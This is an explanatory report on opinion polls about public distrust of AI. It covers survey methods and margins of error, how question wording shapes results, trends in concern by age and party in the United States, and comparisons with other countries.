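# Public distrust of AI and the debate over mass unemployment, surveillance and AI-enabled conflict

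## What does it mean to distrust AI, and how do surveys measure it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that lets computers do work normally done by people, such as writing text, making images and making decisions. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national telephone survey, 51% of American adults had used AI tools to research a topic by March 2026, up from 37% eleven months earlier. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. People's worries include lost jobs, government surveillance and AI-guided weapons. Nearly everything known about these worries comes from opinion polls, which differ a good deal in the people they survey and the questions they use.

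### Four kinds of distrust

Headline writers use "distrust" and "fear" for at least four attitudes. People may doubt that a chatbot's answers are accurate. They may distrust the companies that build AI, or the governments that use and regulate it. They may expect AI to harm society. Or they may worry about their own job, privacy or children. A person can hold some of these attitudes without the others. For example, an accountant may rely on a chatbot all day and feel secure in their own job, but distrust the company that sells the chatbot and expect it to put other people out of work.

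Surveys measure distrust of AI with different questions, and the results vary widely. In March 2026, 76% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll that they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. Its September follow-up, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In March, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities across the economy, but only 30% of employed people worried that it might make their own job obsolete. Any of these figures could be misreported as the share of Americans who distrust AI. The 76% is probably the weakest evidence of hostility, since chatbots do make mistakes and trusting them only some of the time is arguably sensible.

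The attitudes also move separately. In trend figures from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the combined share of people giving the two sceptical responses about AI's answers hardly changed between April 2025 and March 2026, going from 75% to 76%. The share expecting harm rose by eleven points in the same period, and a loss of trust in AI's answers does not seem to explain that rise.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

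In a probability sample, the pollster chooses people at random from the population, which makes it possible to estimate the sampling error. For Quinnipiac's telephone polls, a computer generates random phone numbers and live interviewers call landlines and mobiles, trying each unanswered number at least three times, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*. Other pollsters survey a standing panel online, but they recruit its members at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses.

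An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who sign up to answer surveys, so nobody knows each person's chance of being included. Its results can be badly wrong. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

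Careful opt-in pollsters try to correct this problem. For UMass Lowell's *Survey of American Adults* (2026), the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,092 panel members and kept the 1,000 who best matched the population on gender, age, race and education. Such matching can correct the age mix but not whatever else sets volunteers apart, and people who fill in web surveys as a hobby or for a small reward may well have unusual views on technology.

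Random samples are lopsided too, because some groups answer more readily than others. Pollsters correct this by weighting. If graduates make up half of the people interviewed but only 35% of the population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. Quinnipiac weights by gender, age, education, race and region. Pew Research Center (2026) also weights its yearly reference survey to turnout and vote shares in the 2024 presidential election.

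Weighting has a price, because a sample in which some people count for more than others is less precise than its size suggests. Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults makes a convenient worked example. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence, for a share near one half, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,397) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

Quinnipiac published a margin of 3.3 points, compared with 2.62 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other departures from simple random sampling inflate the variance of the result. The margin grows with the square root of that factor, so the design effect here must be about (3.3 ÷ 2.62)², or 1.6. The 1,397 interviews therefore carry about as much information as 880 would in a simple random sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial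 Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for 1,320 adults, and the same formula gives its published margin of 3.5 points.

Quinnipiac's figure of 55% for expected harm has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true figure plausibly lies between about 52% and 58%. The margin on a lead is wider, because a person who switches sides changes both shares. The 21-point lead of 55% over 34% is well above its margin of roughly 6 points.

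Margins of error cover only the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample, and no formula quantifies the other sources of error. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) note beside their margin that sampling error is not the only reason polls differ, and Fox News's pollsters (2026) add that the wording and order of questions can influence results.

### Five surveys and the missing middle

Roser's comparison, published in November 2026 by the statistics website Our World in Data, is the best available test of how much question wording affects the overall findings. Roser excluded opt-in polls and compared five surveys that use probability samples and publish their full questions.

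For one of the surveys, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Later sections call this the concern measure. Another survey, which Gallup ran with Bentley University, appears in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The others are the Annenberg survey, the March Quinnipiac poll and an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post.

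| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Method | Subject of the question | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Random panel, mostly online | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Random panel, online | More good or more harm | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Random panel, online | Impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
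| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Random telephone calls | More good or more harm in day-to-day life | 34% | Not offered | 55% |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Random panel, online | Good or bad for society | 2% "extremely good" | – | 17% "extremely bad" |

For Ipsos the table gives only the two extreme answers, but Roser finds the negative side ahead overall in all five surveys. When pollsters offer a middle answer, a third to a half of people choose it and 18% or fewer are positive, compared with a third of adults in Quinnipiac's survey, which has no middle answer. The ratio of negative to positive answers is therefore a poor guide to the strength of feeling. It is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, and much of that difference probably comes from the list of answers. The timing of the surveys explains little, since Quinnipiac repeated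 its question in September and found 53% negative and 34% positive.

The five questions differ in subject as well as format, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of format. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters comes closer, because the same people answered two questions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% said AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% said the reverse. When they were asked simply for their view of AI, fewer people took either side, with 46% negative and 26% positive, which left more than a quarter in neither group.

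Roser's title still slightly overstates the case, because it holds less well for questions about particular uses of AI than for questions about AI in general. In the Annenberg survey's spring round, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. Even broad questions can get more positive answers. Balara (2025), in *How do voters feel about AI?*, reports a Fox News poll in which half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, though only 37% called it good for society. Four months later, a clear majority answered Quinnipiac's question on day-to-day life negatively. The two polls differed in population (voters for Fox, all adults for Quinnipiac) and in wording ("a good thing" versus "more good than harm"), and it is hard to say which difference explains the gap.

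### Weakly held opinions

Many people have never thought much about AI before a pollster calls. Their answers are weakly held opinions, which a change in the question's wording can reverse.

Many people say they don't know enough to answer when a survey question offers that option. In March 2026, 46% chose "don't know enough" when Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. On the question about harm in day-to-day life, which had no such option, only 11% gave no opinion, down from 18% in April 2025. Part of the rise in expected harm may therefore reflect people forming an opinion rather than changing one.

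Individual answers are also unstable. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in spring and summer 2026. The national result on AI's expected impact barely moved, but the correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Many people changed their answers, but the changes mostly cancelled out. This is one reason to trust the overall result more than any one person's answer on a given day.

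People also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults online. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reported that 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have said both. Perhaps some of them meant only that either might happen, which is a reasonable view but too weak to support a headline about what people expect.

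The order of questions can matter in the same way. In April 2023 YouGov asked a sample of its opt-in panel about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because nuclear extinction is one way for the human race to end, but naming a vivid cause brought the worry to mind.

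Yet changing the order or wording of questions sometimes makes very little difference. YouGov had designed that survey to check an earlier one in which a question about AI and extinction followed a mention of "profound risks to society and humanity". When YouGov moved that mention to the end, 46% were concerned, the same as before. YouGov also gave three random groups different wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, and support ranged from 57% to 61%. But each group had only about 330 people, so the test could not have detected an effect of a few percentage points.

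Polls by groups with a stake in the answer need a closer look. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", with nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples, and 63% said yes. The quoted wording also fits many everyday tools, and the examples encourage a yes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think significant harm to humanity is very likely if companies develop advanced AI "without proper safeguards". That result depends heavily on the condition and doesn't show how likely people think it is that safeguards will be missing.

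### "Concerned that" and "believes that"

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser adds these figures and concludes that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" of this kind. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what "risk" means.

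If it means any chance above zero, Roser's claim is fairly well supported. People who worry that something could happen presumably think it possible. Some of the 25% who were not concerned may also see a small chance, so 73% may even be too low. In YouGov's 2023 survey, only 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race.

The question can't show that three-quarters of Americans think the danger is substantial, though many readers will take the sentence that way. "Could potentially" is a double hedge, "threaten" is weaker than "destroy", and concern reflects how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Concern and belief can differ sharply. In the same YouGov survey, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures happened to be close, at 44% and 46%.

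Questions about likelihood produce lower figures than Quinnipiac's 73%, but those figures vary. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The surveys also differ in sample, date and other wording, so asking about likelihood instead of concern cannot explain the whole spread. Still, 73% is the share who are concerned, and it would be wrong to quote it as the share who expect a catastrophe.

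### Rules for reading the polls

A few working rules follow for the polls in the rest of this subject.

- Check what the question names. A figure about chatbots' answers is no evidence about trust in companies, and an economy-wide expectation is no evidence of own-job worry.
- Compare a question with its own earlier results before comparing it with another pollster's. Pew worded the concern measure differently in 2021, but the 2022 result under the new wording was almost identical (38% against 37%), so the change probably did little damage.
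- Between two polls the size of Quinnipiac's, ignore a change of less than about 5 points. For small groups the bar is higher: Annenberg's 213 adults under 30 have a margin of nearly 9 points on a single figure.
- Use opt-in polls for contrasts within one survey, such as a test of two wordings, and treat their exact percentages with suspicion.
- When the sponsor wants a particular answer, read the question before the result.
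- Keep the pollster's verb. And a worry, however sincere, may have little salience, meaning little weight in how a person votes or acts.

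## How negative are Americans about AI, and which groups have changed most?

About half of Americans are now more concerned than excited about AI, and fewer than one in ten are more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The overall share has hardly changed since then, but young adults and Democrats have become more concerned, while Republicans and people aged 50 to 64 have become less concerned.

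### The jump of 2023

The figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and the interview dates come from Pew Research Center. The last four columns give the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Interviews | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
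| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 15 percentage points, 14 of them between the second and third surveys. In that period, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by five.

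Concern rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to reach a mass audience, on 30 November 2022, but not immediately. Pew began its December survey twelve days later and still found only 38% more concerned than excited. Whatever changed people's minds came in the following months, when millions of people tried chatbots and AI researchers' warnings filled the news. The polls don't show which of the two mattered more. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, a range that sampling error alone could produce.

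The concern measure records which feeling is greater but not how strong either one is. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern and excitement separately. Eighty percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both. Far more adults were very concerned (38%) than very excited (6%).

Americans with more education or higher incomes are more excited about AI but hardly less concerned. In the same poll, 43% of people with a four-year college degree were at least somewhat excited, compared with 31% of people without one, but nearly the same share of each group was very concerned (39% and 38%). In households with incomes above $200,000, 52% of people were excited, compared with 29% in households with incomes below $50,000. About three-quarters or more of both income groups were concerned.

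### Why one series stayed flat while another rose

Negative views seem to have risen more on the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about daily life than on the concern measure. The share expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 and was little changed in September, at 53%. The concern measure rose only from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026.

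Quinnipiac's series starts too late to include the 2023 jump, but that can't explain why its figure rose afterwards. People who, as noted earlier, had no opinion in 2025 but had formed one by 2026 probably explain much of the rise. In net terms, they account for seven of the eleven points. The other four came from optimists, whose share fell from 38% to 34%. On Pew's question, undecided people can say that they feel both equally, and only about 1% give no answer. Someone who moves from no opinion to mild pessimism therefore raises Quinnipiac's figure but may stay in Pew's middle group.

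Expectations can also worsen without changing the concern measure, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 stays in that category if they become more pessimistic. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 64% to 71% between August 2024 and June 2026, as McClain and Park report, while the concern measure rose by one point. Pew asked both questions of the same panel, so differences in sampling can't explain the gap.

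General concern levelled off after 2023, but more people came to expect harm in 2025 and early 2026. While the overall level of concern held steady, it rose sharply in some groups and fell sharply in others.

### Young adults have changed most

Concern about AI has risen most among adults under 30. In 2021 they were the least worried age group, with 31% more concerned than excited. By June 2026 that share had risen 24 points to 55%, and the share who were mainly excited had fallen from 25% to 11%. Over the same period, concern rose 17 points among people aged 30 to 49, 6 points among those aged 50 to 64, and 16 points among those 65 and over.

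Most of the change among older groups had happened by 2023, but concern among the young rose by eight points in each of the last two years. One rise of that size in a single age group might partly be chance, but two in a row are harder to explain that way.

Among people aged 50 to 64, concern moved the opposite way, falling from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, a change McClain and Park don't discuss. This 12-point fall nearly offsets the 13-point rise among the young over the same period, and together they explain much of why the national figure stood still. The share of 50- to 64-year-olds who are mainly excited about AI barely changed, from 7% to 8%, so most of the shift was into the group that feels equally concerned and excited. In a May 2026 poll of YouGov's opt-in panel, only 19% of people aged 45 to 64 were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, the lowest share of any age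 group (YouGov 2026).

Some of the rise in concern among adults under 30 may come from changes in who is in the group, rather than from people changing their minds. About two-fifths of the adults under 30 in 2026 were still children in 2021, and they could have reached adulthood already wary of AI. The published figures can't separate the two effects, but concern rose by 16 points in the last two years, which is probably too fast for turnover to account for most of it.

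Jobs are one likely reason for the rise, since young adults' expectations of job losses have grown sharply. But they are pessimistic about other subjects too. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, people under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Young adults have also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Most young adults use chatbots, but they are as likely to think the tools hurt their creativity as to think they help it.

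Young Americans are still less likely than baby boomers to be very concerned about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of those born between 1997 and 2008 were very concerned, compared with 39% of those born between 1946 and 1964. The gap between women (44%) and men (32%) was wider. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that women are also more sceptical than men about AI's impact on their own lives, although they are now as likely to use chatbots (men use them more often).

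### Democrats and Republicans have changed places

Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). That gap had closed by June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

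In 2026 Democrats have been more negative about AI than Republicans on every measure with party figures. The table compares Quinnipiac's March poll with YouGov's May poll and a September poll by YouGov and *The Economist*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the September poll.

| Answer | Pollster and month in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
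|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac, March | 49% | 42% | 28% |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society | YouGov, May | 59% | 50% | 46% |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. Including people who were only somewhat concerned brings Quinnipiac's totals to 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, which narrows the gap from 21 points to 11. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Quinnipiac lists independents separately, which leaves a smaller and probably more partisan group on each side. Pew's tie and Quinnipiac's 21-point gap therefore can't be compared directly to conclude that the parties moved that far apart within nine months.

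Confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and summer 2026, and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, according to a Rutgers University survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence hardly changed, and was 46% in summer 2026.

One would expect this pattern if voters were taking their cue from politicians. News about the technology itself, such as a new model or an accident, should push both parties in roughly the same direction, whereas a Republican president who champions AI could push them apart. The Washington Times (2026) mentions the change alongside the arrival of an administration that favours deregulation and rapid AI development. The news site NOTUS reports that opinions on AI in Congress now also largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more safeguards and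 Republicans mostly preferring a hands-off approach.

But cue-taking doesn't explain everything. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and its recent polling, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. If conservatives were simply following the White House, their concern should have dropped. People in both parties also worry about the speed of development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

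A person's party is also a poor predictor of their opinion of AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, measured people's worry about 16 possible problems with AI in October 2025, when the gap between the parties in Pew's surveys had closed. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall worry, and the full statistical model explained only 8% of the variation between people. The parties may have separated somewhat since then, but most disagreement about AI is probably still within groups rather than between them.

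### Anger, use and trust

The Rutgers researchers also asked about emotions. The share of adults who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026, and half said they were worried. Both samples consisted of online volunteers, so the rise is more informative than the exact level. Anger also differs from the concern measured elsewhere, because people can worry about AI without blaming anyone, while anger usually means that they hold somebody responsible.

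Anger grew while AI use spread quickly. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. Surveys that ask stricter questions find lower use. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 40% expected AI to make society worse. Some people are probably in both groups, since *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that views tilted negative even among younger adults.

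The most quoted example of this contrast is Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. A researcher at the university called the contradiction "striking". Both percentages are shares of all adults, so distrust among people who don't use AI could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Even if everyone who trusted AI had also used it for research, 30% of adults, or nearly three in five of the research users, would still have used it without saying that they could trust it most of the time.

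But people can reasonably use a source they don't fully trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, the most common answer, at 49%, was that AI's information can be trusted "some of the time". Someone who holds that view can still ask a chatbot for a list of museums and then check the opening hours. Use isn't always voluntary, either. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it.

The gap is evidence that rising use doesn't mean rising approval, and AI companies shouldn't read their user numbers that way. It doesn't show that people are hypocrites or that they would give the tools up, and it doesn't show whether they check what AI tells them. The Rutgers results give some reason to doubt that they do. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when they judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they averaged 49% correct, compared with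 48% for all respondents.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI more are less afraid of it. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Rutgers found almost no difference in general worry, which was reported by 48% of daily users and half of all adults. But in YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

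These results cover different fears and different years, and early users of AI were unusual in other ways. People may also avoid AI because they already dislike it. Anthropic itself suggests that the calm of its heaviest users probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. These results don't show that worry will fade as more people use AI.

### Which dangers people fear most

Anthropic's survey is also the largest attempt to rank Americans' fears about AI. YouGov interviewed 51,993 members of its online panel, aged 16 and over, in November and December 2025. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if the public's fears look ordinary and manageable. It also published the findings with links to its own proposals for regulation, which the findings appear to support.

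Respondents looked at a list of 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher. On that basis the most widespread fears were:

1. job losses (64%)
2. cognitive dependency, meaning that people rely on AI so much that they can no longer think for themselves (56%)
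3. misinformation (52%).

Job losses were the most common fear in every state and in both parties, with 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common fears. Most people were not worried about the other 17 harms on the list, although at least a quarter had some concern about each.

The published margin of error of 0.6 points makes the survey look more precise than it is, because the sample came from an opt-in panel. The order of the fears is more credible than the percentages, but it reflects only how many people share each fear, so one that a small group felt intensely would rank low. The ranking also depends on which fears the survey listed. In a YouGov survey about the effects of technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government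 surveillance.

People who fear becoming dependent on AI seem to worry mostly about the future or about other people. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Experience may have reassured the people who rely on AI, or people who worry about dependency may take care to avoid it.

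### Human survival, and who would do the harm

In Anthropic's ranking, respondents named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Yet in September 2026, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, though that is not the share who expect a catastrophe.

The two results are compatible. Someone looking through a list of 20 harms may pass over extinction because a lost job or a fake video seems closer, but still say yes when asked about extinction alone. The dates also matter, because Anthropic's fieldwork ended in December 2025, while Quinnipiac polled after public warnings about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaping their makers' control. Without an earlier reading of Quinnipiac's question, nobody can say how much those warnings raised the figure.

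Some of the 73% may be expressing a general unease. In September, 38% were very concerned about human survival, the same share that had been very concerned about AI as such in March. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if many people answered the survival question with their overall feeling about AI. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without singling out AI, 41% were concerned that any technology would cause it. Quinnipiac's hedged wording probably explains part of the gap. Naming a vivid cause may also have brought the worry to mind, as seen earlier with nuclear weapons.

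Quinnipiac then asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. A majority (52%) chose human misuse, 33% chose agents, 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Anthropic's survey used a different sample and method but suggests the same ranking, so the finding that people worry more about misuse looks fairly reliable.

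The question forced people to choose the danger that worried them more, so they may also worry about the other. A third of the public, a large group, worries more about machines acting on their own than about criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. The two categories also overlap. If a criminal gang releases an agent that breaks into hospital computers and then goes further than the gang intended, respondents could reasonably blame either the gang or the agent.

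## Are people in other countries as worried as Americans?

People in other countries are mostly less worried about AI than Americans, who rank at or near the top of most recent international comparisons. Italians, Australians, Brazilians, Greeks and Canadians are close behind, while South Koreans, Israelis and Indians are much less worried. The reasons for these differences are less clear, and pollsters disagree about whether people worldwide are hopeful about AI or afraid of it.

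### The same question in 25 countries

Pew Research Center's concern question gives the cleanest comparison, because Pew also asks it abroad. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia. It surveyed Americans in June. The table shows 15 of the countries. Its last column comes from a separate question on whether people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively.

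| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 44% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 41% | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% | 57% |
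| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 30% | 55% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% | 34% | 53% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 52% | 47% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 55% |
| Median of all 25 | 34% | 42% | 16% | 34% | 55% |

Concerned people outnumbered excited people in 23 of the 25 countries, all except South Korea and Israel. The gap was widest in the United States, at 40 points. Among the larger EU countries, Italians were about as worried as Americans, while Germans were less worried than the median.

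Americans stand out mainly because so many of their young adults are worried. Among people aged 50 and over, 54% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a smaller share than in Brazil (60%), Greece (59%) or Italy (58%). But 47% of Americans under 35 were more concerned, compared with 34% of young Italians, 31% of young Britons and 18% of young Greeks. In most countries young people are much less worried than older people, and this was also true in the United States in 2021.

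India's 19% is low partly because about a quarter of Indians gave none of the three responses. Among those who did give one, 26% were more concerned. The United States and Australia, both near the top, were the only two countries surveyed through panels in which many or most people answer on a screen. People often give more negative answers on a screen than to an interviewer, so the survey method may account for a few points of the American lead.

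Pew has since extended the survey to 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries and has grown in some places. Americans were the third most pessimistic about jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

### Is the world hopeful or afraid?

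Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published a 37-country survey that seems to show the opposite. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults had positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries.

Much of the conflict between the two surveys probably comes from differences in their questions. Someone who feels mildly positive about AI could still be more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. The surveys agree more closely on how countries rank, since Gallup also found high levels of worry in the West. In another 2026 poll, described by GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse.

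The polling company Ipsos asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people excited and whether they make them nervous, so a person can say yes to both. The 2026 edition of its AI Monitor covers 32 countries, and Ipsos (2026) gives these regional results:

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
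| North America | 29% | 65% |

People in Asia and the Pacific are slightly more nervous about AI than Europeans, but far more of them are excited about it. Opinion of AI may be getting worse. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had found that this view became more common in many countries between 2022 and 2025.

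The Stanford index, a yearly compilation by the university's institute for human-centred AI, draws on Ipsos and Pew for its chapter on public opinion, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of these findings. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) lists South-East Asian countries among the most optimistic and reports that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly. That figure can mislead as evidence of optimism, because a person who expects to lose their job to AI could also agree.

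### Who answers online surveys

Ipsos interviews people mostly online. This causes limited bias in rich countries, but in countries such as India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, online samples include too many educated, well-off people from cities. Pew found that people with more education and people who are online almost constantly tend to be less worried about AI, so the sampling bias probably makes poorer countries look more enthusiastic about AI than they are.

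India shows how unrepresentative online polls can be. The public relations firm Edelman, which also surveys people online, reported in early 2023 that 77% of Indians trusted AI, the highest figure of any country it covered, according to Axios (2023). Two years later, Pew interviewed Indians in person and found that only 46% had heard or read even a little about AI, so Edelman's figure can't describe the whole country. Published margins of error don't account for this problem. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll of about 1,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US in October 2025, has a margin of 3.1 points in every country, although internet access varies between them.

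The same caution applies to the broadest study of trust, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which used online panels in 47 countries. The researchers worked with KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, over 48,000 people took part between November 2024 and January 2025, and more than half of people were unwilling to trust AI.

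### How much is there to explain?

Nationality is a weak predictor of a person's attitude to AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey by research institutes in 29 countries. It found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

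Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI ranges from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States, but people differ far more within countries than between them. The national shares have a mean of about 35% and a standard deviation of 9.5 points. If each person is counted as either mainly concerned (1) or not (0), the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.227. The variance between countries is 0.095², or about 0.009, which is 4% of the total.

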